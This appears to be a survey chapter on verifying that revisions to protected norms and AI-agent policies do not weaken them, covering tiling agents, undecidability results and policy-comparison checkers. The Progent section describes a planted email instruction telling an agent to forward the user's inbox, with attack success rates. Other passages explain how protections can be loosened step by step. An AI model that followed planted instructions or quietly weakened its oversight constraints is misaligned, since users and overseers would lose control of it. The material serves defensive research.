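In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied this problem for AI systems that build their own successors. They wanted each agent to approve a very similar successor with similar goals, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to formalise this runs into what they called the Löbian obstacle.

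Some apparent solutions don't work. Limiting the length of proofs is not enough, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that naive fixes can lead to a "procrastination paradox", in which an agent puts off an important task because it reasons that its successor will make sure the task gets done. Each successor reasons the same way, so the task never gets done.

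*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests one way to get a weaker guarantee, which is to let the successor find proofs but not act on them. A new checker would then submit a proof for each revision, and a small program that never changes would verify it line by line, so nobody would have to trust the new checker in general. However, revisions must not be able to change the small program, and the new checker can't use any principle of reasoning that this program doesn't accept.

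Other work changes how agents reason. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and presents two replacements that avoid the problem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, drop the demand for proof and study agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes. The Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and the paper sketches conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time. One condition is that an agent correctly foresees its own later choices. *Tiling Without Omniscience* calculates that any error in this foresight weakens the guarantee by the same amount, so the error remains a permanent obstacle unless it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

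### Recent designs for AI agents

*The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a checker for changes to an AI agent's recorded state, which includes its memories, beliefs and norms but not the weights of its language model. Whoever proposes a change submits a signed record of who authorised it, what it alters and what evidence supports it. The verdict is "valid" if every check passes, "invalid" if any check finds a violation, and "indeterminate" if there is no violation but some required evidence is missing. A policy can mark certain norms as non-amendable. Deleting one is invalid even if the proposer has authority to submit amendments and all the signatures are genuine.

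He and Yu's program gave the right verdict on all 1,152 test cases. On the 576 standard cases, a program that compared only the wording of the old and new states accepted 60% of the invalid changes and rejected 51 of the 240 legitimate ones. A program that checked only the record's origin and signatures accepted 80% of the invalid changes. He and Yu did not test any real agents. They generated the cases and the correct answers from their own specification, so the perfect score shows that the program follows that specification.

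The program's own check on norms covers only records that the policy marks as non-amendable, so it would probably miss a redefinition. Suppose the release rule is such a record, and a separate entry defines "staff". An authorised and well-documented change to that entry would leave the rule's record untouched, and the other checks cover evidence and authority, not the effect on the rule. The designer could mark the definition as non-amendable too, or have outside evaluators judge what a change means. In the second case, He and Yu's guarantee depends on the evaluators being right.

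He and Yu also prove a general version of the two-line argument above. If every policy in a series protects certain norms, and every change preserves them, the norms are still there at the end. They note that this does not prove resistance to "gradual policy weakening". The theorem does not cover an amendment that lifts the protection, so the two-step route is still possible unless the policy blocks it. Whoever runs their program also supplies the policy, and can therefore decide what counts as non-amendable.

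*Secure Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) concentrates on who may change an agent's policy. In its model, "teachers" can update how long a tool permit lasts and the priorities an AI system uses to choose between permitted actions. Nobody can change the hard rules, such as the ban on sending confidential data to a public destination. The system accepts an update only if the evidence for both the teacher's identity and the update's source is confirmed, rather than refuted, unknown or contradictory. Drechsler and Plump searched 6,262 states and more than 72 million transitions of their program and found no violation of the six security properties they had proved for the model.

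None of those properties requires comparing the old policy with the new one. The program checks that the new values are within fixed bounds and that the version number is the next in sequence. A confirmed teacher could therefore reduce the priority of privacy from 40 to 0 and extend permits from 2 time steps to 100. The hard rules are safe because teachers can't change them. Drechsler and Plump suggest that a later version could let teachers update these rules too, with additional structural checks but no new mechanism. Checking the format and version number wouldn't show whether a new hard rule was weaker, so the program would also need to compare what the old and new rules forbid.

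*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes two tiers of rules for AI agents that control buildings. In the main example, an ordinary rule keeps offices between 21 and 26 °C in summer, and the tenants' agent can raise the upper limit by one degree if it logs its consent. An entrenched rule sets an absolute ceiling of 28 °C. Changing the ceiling requires notice, the consent of every class of affected party and a human signature.

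A separate program, the verifier, predicts the effect of each command and blocks any that might break the ceiling. In the example, its predictions can be off by 1.2 degrees, so it blocks a plan with a predicted peak of 27.5 °C and allows one with a peak of 26.7 °C. The verifier re-estimates this margin every week. If the margin fell to 0.4 degrees, the 27.5 °C plan would pass the ceiling check even though nobody had changed the ceiling. This is fine if the predictions have improved, but a faulty calibration that shrank the margin would weaken the protection. Ghoroghi therefore wants every change to the enforcement software recorded and the margins open to inspection. The proposal is a research agenda, and its figures are illustrative.

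### Rules that can only tighten

The main objection to a ban on weakening is that it makes mistakes permanent. The hospital's original rule allows release on eight of the 12 requests, and every revision that tightens the rules forbids release on at least one of those eight. Under the whole-set test, the hospital can't release anything after at most eight such revisions. A test against the original constraint lets the hospital undo later mistakes, but not mistakes in the original constraint.

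Excessive strictness is also hard to detect. Ghoroghi points out that thermometers will show the result if the verifier wrongly permits a command, but a command it wrongly refuses never runs, so nobody can measure what would have happened. Records of past decisions will therefore tend to make an overly strict rule look better than it is.

The usual reply is that a separate authority can decide whether to loosen the constraint, so a revision judged "weaker" goes to that authority instead of being rejected. The hospital's board could tighten the release rule by itself, but would need a patients' council's agreement to restore access for nurses who now work for a staffing company. In Ghoroghi's design, an agent can appeal a refusal to an independent body, where people can rerun the refused plan on a more detailed model using the weather that actually occurred.

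Ghoroghi would entrench a rule in this way only if the worst harm from letting the parties who are present change it exceeds the worst harm from rigidity and delay. The harm from such changes often falls on people who are absent. The 28 °C ceiling qualifies because it protects occupants who take no part in the negotiations and may be unusually sensitive to heat.

When a separate authority must approve any loosening, the constraint is only as strong as that authority's judgement and independence. If the board can appoint the patients' council, it can fill the council with allies and then ask it to approve a weakening. The rules on who sits on the council therefore need the same protection as the constraint.

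## Questions no checker can always answer

For some kinds of comparison, no algorithm always gives the right answer. Earlier examples involved expressive description logics, recursive definitions and timed automata. This also happens with ordinary-sounding rules about who supervises whom, what a program will do or who may pass on a permission.

### Rules with "every" and "some"

First-order logic is the standard language for statements about things and the relations between them. A norm needs its full strength when it combines relations with nested uses of "every" and "some", as in "every record must have a custodian whose supervisor has met every patient on the ward". A short argument shows that nobody can build a perfect checker for such norms:

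1. Take any first-order sentence φ and make it the protected constraint in a rule book that contains nothing else.
2. Propose to delete it. The empty rule book forbids nothing.
3. The deletion is therefore harmless exactly when φ forbade nothing, which means that φ is true in every possible situation. Logicians call such a sentence valid.

A perfect checker would therefore decide validity, and Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can. Even short sentences can be hard to classify. "If one person supervises everybody, then everybody has a supervisor" is valid, so the hospital could delete it without weakening its rules. "If everybody has a supervisor, then one person supervises everybody" isn't valid, because it forbids a team of two doctors who supervise only each other.

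The problem becomes undecidable if norms can mention even one relation between two things, such as "supervises". It stays decidable if norms mention only properties of individual things, such as being a contractor or having consented.

Gödel proved that every valid sentence has a finite proof. A checker that works through all possible proofs will therefore eventually approve every harmless revision, but it may search forever when the revision is a weakening. It can search for counterexamples at the same time, but some weakenings have only infinite counterexamples. Suppose a rule forbids a hospital from meeting all three of these conditions: everybody supervises somebody, nobody supervises themselves, and anyone who supervises a supervisor also supervises that person's subordinates. A hospital with finitely many people can't meet all three, because the chain of supervision would loop back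 and somebody would supervise themselves. Deleting the rule is therefore harmless for any real hospital, but it is a weakening if M, the model of what can happen, includes infinite hospitals.

Restricting M to finite hospitals of every size reverses the problem. The checker can then eventually find any counterexample by trying hospitals in order of size, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can confirm every harmless revision.

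### Rules about what a program will do

Let P be any computer program that takes no input, and suppose somebody starts it on the day of the amendment. Here are the old and new rules:

- Old: do not release a record without the patient's consent.
- New: do not release a record without the patient's consent, unless P has halted.

If P runs forever, the exception never applies and the revision is harmless. If P halts after a billion steps, a release made just afterwards is a counterexample. A checker that always answered correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, and Turing proved that no algorithm can.

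The same construction works on a program's code. If P sends nothing itself, and an agent's new code runs P before emailing a record to an outsider, the code breaks the ban exactly when P halts. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, generalises this to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it has that property.

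The theorem applies to a norm that depends on what arbitrary software will ever do, such as "install only programs that never send records outside". It doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 1,000 lines, or of its first million steps, since a checker can count the lines or run the steps. A drafter can often remove the need to predict what a program will do by regulating each attempt as it happens, as in "block every attempt to send a record outside".

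### Rules about who brings something about

Suppose the hospital's software sends out a record only if two clerks both approve, and that the patient hasn't consented.

| Clerk A | Clerk B | Record goes out? | Whose choice guarantees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves | approves | yes | only A's and B's together |
| approves | refuses | no | B's alone |
| refuses | approves | no | A's alone |
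| refuses | refuses | no | A's alone, and B's alone |

The hospital now replaces "no clerk or group of clerks may see to it that a record goes out without consent" with "no clerk may see to it that a record goes out without consent". The first row is a counterexample because the two clerks together guarantee the release but neither does so alone, so only the old rule forbids what they do.

STIT logic, named after the phrase "sees to it that", expresses such rules. An agent sees to it that p if p is true in every outcome compatible with the agent's present choice, whatever the others choose. A group sees to it that p if p is true in every outcome compatible with all its members' present choices. The logic also assumes that agents choose independently, so any combination of their choices is possible.

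*Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) shows that if the rules mention only individuals, the existence of a counterexample is decidable. The problem is NEXPTIME-complete for two or more agents and NP-complete for one.

Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008) proved in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency* that, with groups, the problem is undecidable once there are three agents. With three clerks, an outcome corresponds roughly to a triple of choices. "A and B see to it that p" means that, given A's and B's choices, p is true whatever C chooses. The three possible pairs of clerks therefore give three operators, each varying one choice and holding the other two fixed. Maddux had already proved that S5³, a logic with exactly these operators, is undecidable, and Herzig and Schwarzentruber translated its formulas into statements about groups.

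The result depends on there being no limit on the number of choices. If three clerks can each only approve or refuse, a checker can go through all eight combinations.

The difficulty also depends on which groups the rules mention. Herzig and Schwarzentruber report that if each group contains the previous one, as with the head clerk, the records office and the whole staff, the problem is only NP-complete. They conjecture that it becomes undecidable when a rule book mentions three groups that overlap in different ways, such as three committees where each pair shares members. In *Fixing Group STIT*, Khaitovich (2023) also suggests a philosophical reason to restrict the groups, which is that not every set of people acts as a collective. A hospital could reasonably list the committees its rules are about, but the list would miss two clerks who conspire.

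Rules about what groups *can* do may be easier to compare than rules about what they actually do. "No two clerks should be able to release a record by themselves" can be written in coalition logic, which has a single operator for "this group can make p true next". The satisfiability problem for coalition logic is PSPACE-complete.

### Rules that follow pairs through time

The temporal rules so far concerned one record at a time. First-order temporal logic adds "every" and "some" to the operators for "always" and "eventually", so a rule can cover any number of patients and clerks. Over an endless series of days, this logic is harder to check than first-order logic alone. No procedure can list all its valid sentences or all its invalid ones, so a checker may run forever whether or not a sentence is valid.

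Monodic formulas are the best-known way out. In a monodic formula, each part that begins with a temporal operator refers to at most one unspecified thing. Compare two rules:

- "Every patient who complains must eventually get an answer." Only the patient has to be followed through time, so the rule is monodic.
- "A clerk who has opened a patient's record may never afterwards handle that patient's complaint." Clerk and patient have to be followed as a pair, so the rule isn't monodic.

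Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev proved in 2000 that comparing monodic rules is decidable if their non-temporal part also belongs to a suitable decidable fragment, such as one with only properties or only two variables. Without the monodic restriction, comparing rules is undecidable even if they use only properties and two variables.

This boundary is awkward because many conflict-of-interest rules are about pairs. A drafter can sometimes treat a pair as one thing, for example by opening a "case" for each clerk and patient and writing the rule about cases. That stops working when another rule depends on a case still belonging to the same patient next year, which is again a fact about a pair over time.

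### Permissions that people can pass on

Suppose the hospital protects the norm "no contractor may ever get permission to read a medical file", and has two rules about permissions:

- Anyone with permission to scan a file can make a copy, which she then owns.
- The owner of a file can let anyone read it, including herself.

An amendment allows contractors to scan files. It doesn't mention reading, but a contractor can now scan a medical file, own the copy and give himself permission to read it.

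In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this problem for computers. Their model is a table with a row for each user or process and a column for each file, user or process. Each cell lists the row's rights over the column. Commands check that certain rights are present and then add or delete rights, or create or destroy users and files. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell that lacked it. Because an owner can always hand out rights deliberately, Harrison and colleagues recommend removing everyone the owner trusts from the table before looking for leaks.

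They proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a right will leak. The proof turns the table into a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape of unlimited length:

1. Each cell of the tape is a user who owns the next user in line.
2. The symbol in a cell is a right that this user has over herself. The machine's current state is another such right, held by the user at the machine's present position.
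3. Each instruction becomes a command that checks the state and the symbol, replaces them and passes the state to a neighbour. If the machine runs past the end of the line, the command creates a new user.
4. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state.

No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it reaches its final state, so none can detect every leak. The problem can be undecidable even for one fixed set of commands, because some Turing machines can simulate all the others.

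Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and repaired two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affects this theorem. They also note that "a cell that lacked it" is ambiguous. If a nurse starts with a permission, loses it and gets it back, the permission has leaked compared with the moment before it was regained, but not compared with the start. The comparison with the start seems closer to what a protected constraint is for, but whether a permission can leak in that sense is also undecidable.

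| What the permission rules allow | Can a checker always detect leaks? |
|---|---|
| everything in the model | no |
| everything except deleting rights or destroying users and files | no |
| everything except creating users and files | yes, PSPACE-complete |
| only one change per command | yes, NP-complete |

The second row comes from *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes. Some specific systems are much easier to check. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes one by Jones, Lipton and Snyder for which a checker needs only linear time.

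The theorem applies to a norm that protects future permissions when the other norms let people pass permissions on and add new people or files without limit. It doesn't apply to the usual ban on releasing records, because that ban forbids the act regardless of who has permission to perform it.

### What undecidability leaves open

An undecidable problem can have many easy instances. The exception for P is obviously harmless if P counts upwards forever, and obviously not if P halts after three steps. But suppose P searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and halts when it finds one. To approve that revision, a checker would need a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

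Harrison and colleagues compare their theorem with the fact that no algorithm can tell, for every grammar of a certain common type, whether the grammar is ambiguous (allows two readings of some text). Designers of programming languages work around this with a test called LR(k). A grammar that passes is unambiguous, but one that fails may be unambiguous too. Most programming languages have a grammar that passes. Harrison and colleagues wanted a similar test for permissions but didn't find one that covered realistic systems.

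A sound checker can block weakenings despite undecidability, because it can return "unknown" and hold the revision back when it can't settle the question. Making an exception depend on a hard mathematical question therefore won't get it approved. An honest proposer may have to wait, but she can usually redraft instead, because few hospital rules need to depend on an open problem such as Goldbach's conjecture.

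### Four responses

| Response | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Restrict the language of the rules | norms that the language can't express |
| Use a sound but incomplete test | some harmless revisions |
| Search up to a fixed size | assurance about anything larger |
| Require a proof from the proposer | harmless revisions that nobody manages to prove |

**Restricting the language** is the only one of the four options that gives a sound, complete checker that is certain to stop. The hospital could allow only nested groups, monodic rules or permission systems in which nobody creates accounts. But drafters may still want norms that the restricted language can't express, and they may move the difficult part into an undefined word, such as "authorised". The checker will then compare the rules correctly without addressing the point in dispute.

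**A sound but incomplete test** doesn't restrict the rule language. For permissions, a checker could ignore deletions and treat all newly created users and files as a single one. Commands in the model of Harrison and colleagues check only that rights are present, never that they are absent, so this simplification can add extra rights to the table but can't leave out any that the real commands could grant. The table now has a fixed size, and the checker adds every right that some command could add until nothing changes. If no contractor can read a medical file at that point, no contractor will ever be able to. The test can raise false alarms, though. If a nurse scans a medical file and a contractor scans a blank form, the checker merges the two copies and wrongly reports that the contractor can read the medical file.

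**A bounded search** might run P for a million steps or try every sequence of 20 commands. As with traces of bounded length, finding no counterexample means "unknown", unless someone has proved that the smallest counterexample must fit within the bound. Such a bound exists when each command makes only one change, because a fairly short sequence of commands can then cause any possible leak. For arbitrary programs there is no computable bound. If there were, running P for that long would solve the halting problem.

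**Requiring a proof** moves the work of finding one from the checker to the proposer. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s as proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys the safety rules of the computer receiving it. An amendment can likewise carry a proof that the new norm set still forbids everything the protected constraint forbade. The checker only has to verify each step, which is decidable even when finding the proof isn't.

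For norms in first-order logic, every harmless revision can be proved harmless, though there is no computable bound on the proof's length. For norms about programs, any sound proof system the hospital chooses will leave some harmless revisions without a proof. If every harmless revision had one, a checker could solve the halting problem by running a program P while searching for a proof that P never halts, since one of the two would always succeed.

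Opponents of an amendment can submit a counterexample, which is often much shorter than a proof that the amendment is safe. Harrison and colleagues note that when each command makes one change, every leak has a short proof, but the absence of leaks probably doesn't always have one.

### What proofs cost

Until recently, a strong objection to requiring proofs was that they took a lot of labour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that proving software free of bugs has historically taken years of expert effort. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the language model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

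The work started from fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on random inputs to find crashes. Anthropic turned each test into a statement that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote proofs for 239 such programs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project took a few weeks. Testing every input instead would have been impossible, since there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs of that size.

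OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a total of a billion lines. Nobody will read proofs this long, but a proof checker makes that unnecessary. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Trying to prove a program safe can also show that it is unsafe. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

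Claude failed to prove some targets. The proofs it did produce assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on models of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They don't cover faulty hardware or code that the program loads from separate libraries as it runs. A library may also have bugs that its fuzz tests never trigger, or return wrong answers without crashing.

Most amendments to a written rule book would need far shorter proofs, because the rules are short. The Anthropic project is a closer comparison for an agent that rewrites its own code, as Ouroboros does. It suggests that requiring proofs of simple properties is now practical for some substantial software. However, a proof needs a precise statement of the property, and "never crashes" is much easier to state precisely than "preserves the operator's power to shut the agent down".

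Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. For a protected constraint, the guardians should make those choices, not the proposer. The checker should generate the statement to be proved from the stored constraint, the new norm set and its own M. A proposer who could choose the statement might submit a valid proof of something harmless but irrelevant, or assume that contractors never ask for billing records.

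The software a program runs on also has to work. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a compression program that had been proved correct with the proof checker Lean. The test exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, code that the program relies on but the proof didn't cover.

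## Checkers for access rules and agent policies

Most rules about who may use which data don't need the features that make comparison undecidable. Like the hospital's release rule, they allow or deny each request based only on its own properties, so a program can compare two versions completely. Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues presented an early program of this kind, Margrave, in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (2005). It reads policies written in XACML, a standard language for access rules.

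### Listing every changed answer

An XACML request lists attribute values, such as "role: student", "action: assign" and "resource: external grades". The policy returns "permit", "deny" or, when no rule covers the request, "not applicable". Margrave treats each attribute value as a yes-or-no variable and turns the policy into a decision diagram, a flow chart that tests one variable at a time and ends in a result. The diagram tests variables in a fixed order, stores identical parts only once and omits tests that don't affect the result. This usually keeps it small, although in the worst case its size grows exponentially with the number of variables.

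Margrave compares two versions of a policy by following both diagrams at once. When both reach an answer, it records the pair, such as "not applicable before, permit now". The paths that end in two different answers describe every request whose answer changed.

Fisler and colleagues illustrate this with a university. Faculty may view and assign both internal and external grades, and students may receive external grades. The university then adds teaching assistants (TAs), and a careless drafter gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave reports eight new grants:

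| Who makes the request | Internal grades | External grades |
|---|---|---|
| TA who isn't a student | view, assign | view, assign |
| TA who is also a student | view, assign | view, assign |

Four of the eight changes involve external grades, which the new role should not have affected. In the corrected version, TAs may view and assign only internal grades, and these permissions are the only changes listed.

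Margrave can produce this list without a written statement of what the policy should prevent, but a person then has to notice any grant that looks wrong. With a protected constraint, the checker can find violations itself by keeping only the new grants that the constraint forbids. If the constraint is "no student may assign external grades", one of the eight new grants remains as the counterexample, and it lets a student who works as a TA assign an external grade.

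The list also depends on which requests can occur. XACML lets a single request name several actions, so under the university's first policy a student could get permission to assign a grade by including that action in a legitimate request to receive one. Fisler and colleagues therefore told Margrave to assume that each request has one action, and also that nobody is both faculty and student. Such assumptions shrink M, the model of what can happen, so a false one can hide a weakening. They can also stop being enough, as they did when the university let faculty members' families take courses and a professor married to another professor could both assign and receive external grades.

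Margrave was fast even on a 2005 computer with a 1.5 GHz processor. Its largest test was a policy for a program that manages conference papers. The policy had 50 variables, and so over a quadrillion combinations of values. Margrave took about two seconds to load it and two milliseconds to compare two versions. Alloy, a general-purpose modelling tool, ran out of memory before it could handle even a third of that policy. Speed therefore wasn't the main obstacle for plain access rules, even then.

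### When permit and deny rules conflict

Suppose the university permits faculty to assign grades and forbids students to do so, and a professor enrols in a colleague's course. Both rules apply to her. XACML makes the drafter choose a setting that determines which rule prevails:

| Setting | May the professor assign grades? |
|---|---|
| Permit overrides | yes |
| Deny overrides | no |
| First applicable rule, faculty rule listed first | yes |
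| First applicable rule, student rule listed first | no |

A drafter who switches the setting from "deny overrides" to "permit overrides" weakens the ban on students without changing either rule. Swapping the order of the rules can have the same effect. Margrave detects both changes because it applies the setting when it builds the diagram.

The setting also determines how much a checker has to examine. If deny rules always prevail, as they do in AWS's access languages, nobody can weaken a ban by adding rules, so the checker only has to look at deletions and edits. If permit rules prevail, any new permit rule might override the ban.

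The difference between "deny" and "not applicable" can matter too, even though both normally block the request. Suppose a revision changes the answer for some request from "deny" to "not applicable". The request is still blocked. But if the university later combines this policy with another that permits the request, and deny rules prevail, the request will be allowed, whereas the old version would have blocked it. A checker that records only "allowed" or "blocked" misses this weakening, but Margrave's list shows it because it distinguishes all the answers.

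### Asking a solver for a newly allowed request

Margrave needs a separate variable for each attribute value, which doesn't work for file names or other text with endless possibilities. Newer checkers use an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver to numbers, text and other kinds of data. For policies in which deny rules prevail, the method has three steps:

1. Write a formula Old(x) that is true when at least one permit rule in the old policy matches request x and no deny rule does. Write New(x) in the same way for the new policy.
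2. Ask the solver for an x that makes New(x) ∧ ¬Old(x) true.
3. If the solver finds one, the new policy allows a request that the old one blocked. If it proves that there is none, the new policy allows nothing new.

Suppose the hospital lets contractors read files whose names match "records/billing/\*", where the asterisk stands for any text. Somebody shortens this to "records/b\*". The solver can return "records/biopsies/17", which only the new policy lets contractors read. It might also return "records/b", which matches the new pattern but probably isn't the name of any file. The revision still allows new access, but the second result doesn't help a reviewer much.

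To guard a single protected constraint c instead of the whole policy, the checker replaces ¬Old(x) with "c forbids x". *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025) searches both for a request that only the new policy allows and for one that only the old policy allows. The two results show whether the policies are equivalent, one is stricter, or they are incomparable.

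AWS uses this method in a tool called Zelkova. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes how Zelkova translates AWS's policy language into formulas, and notes that the problem Zelkova solves is PSPACE-complete. The solver may therefore fail to return an answer for some inputs.

Customers can use Zelkova through the CheckNoNewAccess command. AWS explains that the command takes an existing policy and a new one and returns PASS if it finds no new access and FAIL if it does. The "existing" policy can also be a fixed reference policy, so customers can compare every revision with the same original.

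The command has no "unknown" verdict. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the check fails in the rare cases where the analyser can't determine whether a policy grants new access, and people can then examine the policy. This is the cautious choice for a protected constraint, but a reviewer who sees FAIL doesn't know at first whether the solver found new access or failed to reach an answer.

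Results from an academic tool give some idea of how often a solver times out. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, compared 546 pairs of AWS policies, each an original and an altered version. The altered version was looser in 302 pairs, stricter in 48, equivalent in 126 and incomparable in 44. The other 26 comparisons, just under 5%, timed out. Zelkova's rate on customers' policies may be quite different, because it is a different tool and most of the policies in the study were mutations of a few dozen real ones.

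### Features that the languages leave out

Margrave handles only part of XACML. Its guarantee doesn't cover policies that use complex conditions, different data types, requests from several people at once or resources arranged in hierarchies. Fisler and colleagues thought some kinds of condition were better suited to simulation and testing.

Amazon instead restricted the language itself when it designed Cedar, which applications use for access rules. Cedar has no loops or user-defined functions, so each condition becomes a finite formula. Every policy must also match the application's schema, which defines the attributes that conditions can mention.

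Cedar's symbolic compiler translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) report in *AUTOCEDAR* that the compiler can decide, for the part of the language it supports, whether a second policy permits every request that the first permits. If the second policy doesn't, the compiler returns a concrete request as a counterexample.

AutoCedar, their own system, uses these comparisons to hold a new policy between two limits. The new policy may permit only requests that a "ceiling" policy permits, and it must permit every request that a "floor" policy permits. In one example, a musician shares an album online. The ceiling lets band members and the producer download tracks that aren't under embargo, and nobody else. The floor for band members requires that they can download those tracks. A policy that blocks everybody stays within the ceiling but fails the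 floor. The hospital could use a floor to stop a tightened release rule from cutting off its nurses.

AutoCedar sets ceilings only for actions that the written requirements mention. If the requirements don't mention deleting tracks, a policy that lets every fan delete them would pass. Cedar blocks deletion unless a rule permits it, but no ceiling would stop someone from adding such a rule. A guardian who uses ceilings therefore needs one for every action in the schema, including those that nobody expects to allow.

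### Narrowing and expansion in Progent

AI agents act through tool calls, such as "send this email" or "read these files", and a policy can specify which calls an agent may make. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a policy for each task and revise it as the agent learns more. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and rules that forbid calls override rules that allow them.

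An attacker can plant text that misleads both the agent and the model that revises the policy. Progent therefore checks each revision with an SMT solver. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed, the revision is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, it is an expansion and needs approval.

In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent learns from the list that it must summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. While reading the emails, the agent finds an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox.

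| Proposed change | Verdict |
|---|---|
| also allow reading emails, looking up the user's Slack details and sending Slack messages | expansion |
| allow Slack messages only to the user | narrowing |
| also allow sending email, as the attacker wants | expansion |

The first and third changes both need approval because the solver detects that each allows something new. Only the first serves the user's task, but the solver can't determine this, so whoever approves expansions has to judge it.

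Shi and colleagues give two definitions of "expansion" and "narrowing" that differ slightly. In their overview, a revision is an expansion if it allows a strictly larger set of calls, and a narrowing otherwise. Taken literally, this would make a revision that banned Slack messages and allowed email to strangers a narrowing, since neither the old nor the new set of calls contains the other. Their formal definition and algorithm correctly classify it as an expansion because it allows at least one new call.

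Progent also supports permanent policies, which an organisation can write by hand and rank above the policy for each task. Its algorithm enforces any explicit ban in the permanent policy. But when the permanent policy has no rule about a call, the task's policy decides, and it may allow a call that the permanent policy alone would have blocked by default. So the algorithm doesn't guarantee what Shi and colleagues state, that the combination never allows more than the permanent policy does alone. A protected constraint should therefore be written as an explicit ban rather than left to the default.

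Shi and colleagues tested Progent with the language model GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. But Progent approved every expansion automatically in this test, to imitate a careless user, so its comparison of policies didn't block anything, and the reduction came from the policies themselves. Even when Progent kept the first policy throughout the task, attacks succeeded only 2.5% of the time.

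When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so the comparison let the reviewer skip the other 94%. This is a good reason to use the comparison, but the 6% figure measures the reviewer's workload, not how well people judge the expansions they see.

Progent compares individual calls, so it can't detect when a revision allows the same calls in a more dangerous order. Trident's automata cover that case.

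### Comparing one condition at a time

A much simpler program can compare policies if they consist of short lists of conditions. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, built one for Edge SkillGuard, which controls when AI agents may operate locks, sirens and cameras in a home. Its policy for unlocking the front door has six guards, all of which must hold. Four require a current authorisation from the home's main agent. The other two require evidence of the resident's presence that comes from a phone, a camera or a door button and is less than 30 seconds old. A deny condition blocks the request when the home is in vacation or lockdown mode.

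Other software may rewrite the agent's instructions freely, but a revised policy takes effect automatically only if it passes two tests:

- Each old guard follows from a single new guard on the same item. For example, "less than 30 seconds old" follows from "less than 15 seconds old".
- Whenever an old deny condition matches, some particular new deny condition matches too.

These tests are sound. If the new policy allows a request, all the new guards hold, so all the old ones do too. No new deny condition matches, so no old one does either. The old policy would therefore also have allowed the request. The comparison takes less than 20 microseconds, and the program's code is short enough for a person to read.

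Zhan and colleagues had six model setups revise the front-door policy in four ways, two stricter and two looser. One looser version accepted radio-beacon signals up to 120 seconds old. The other dropped a check that the authorisation was current and allowed unlocking in vacation mode. Every setup made the requested changes. Edge SkillGuard blocked all 12 loosenings and accepted all 12 tightenings. The 12 loosenings are a small sample from only two requests, but Edge SkillGuard also blocked 140 others that Zhan and colleagues generated systematically.

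They also used the tests on policies that models had compiled from written rules. The program compared each draft with a minimal policy containing the four authorisation guards. Of the 30 drafts, 28 passed on the first attempt. The other two lacked a mandatory guard, and the model corrected both after one error message. All 30 then matched the reference policies that Zhan and colleagues had written. The tests alone didn't guarantee this match, because they don't check whether a formal policy captures what the written rules meant. A draft that kept the four guards but accepted a presence reading 300 seconds old would also have passed.

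The price of such a simple program is that it refuses some harmless revisions. Suppose a drafter deletes the deny condition "mode is vacation or lockdown" and adds the guard "mode is neither vacation nor lockdown". In Edge SkillGuard, a guard fails if the information it needs is missing, whereas a deny condition doesn't match in that case. If every other guard holds, the two versions behave as follows:

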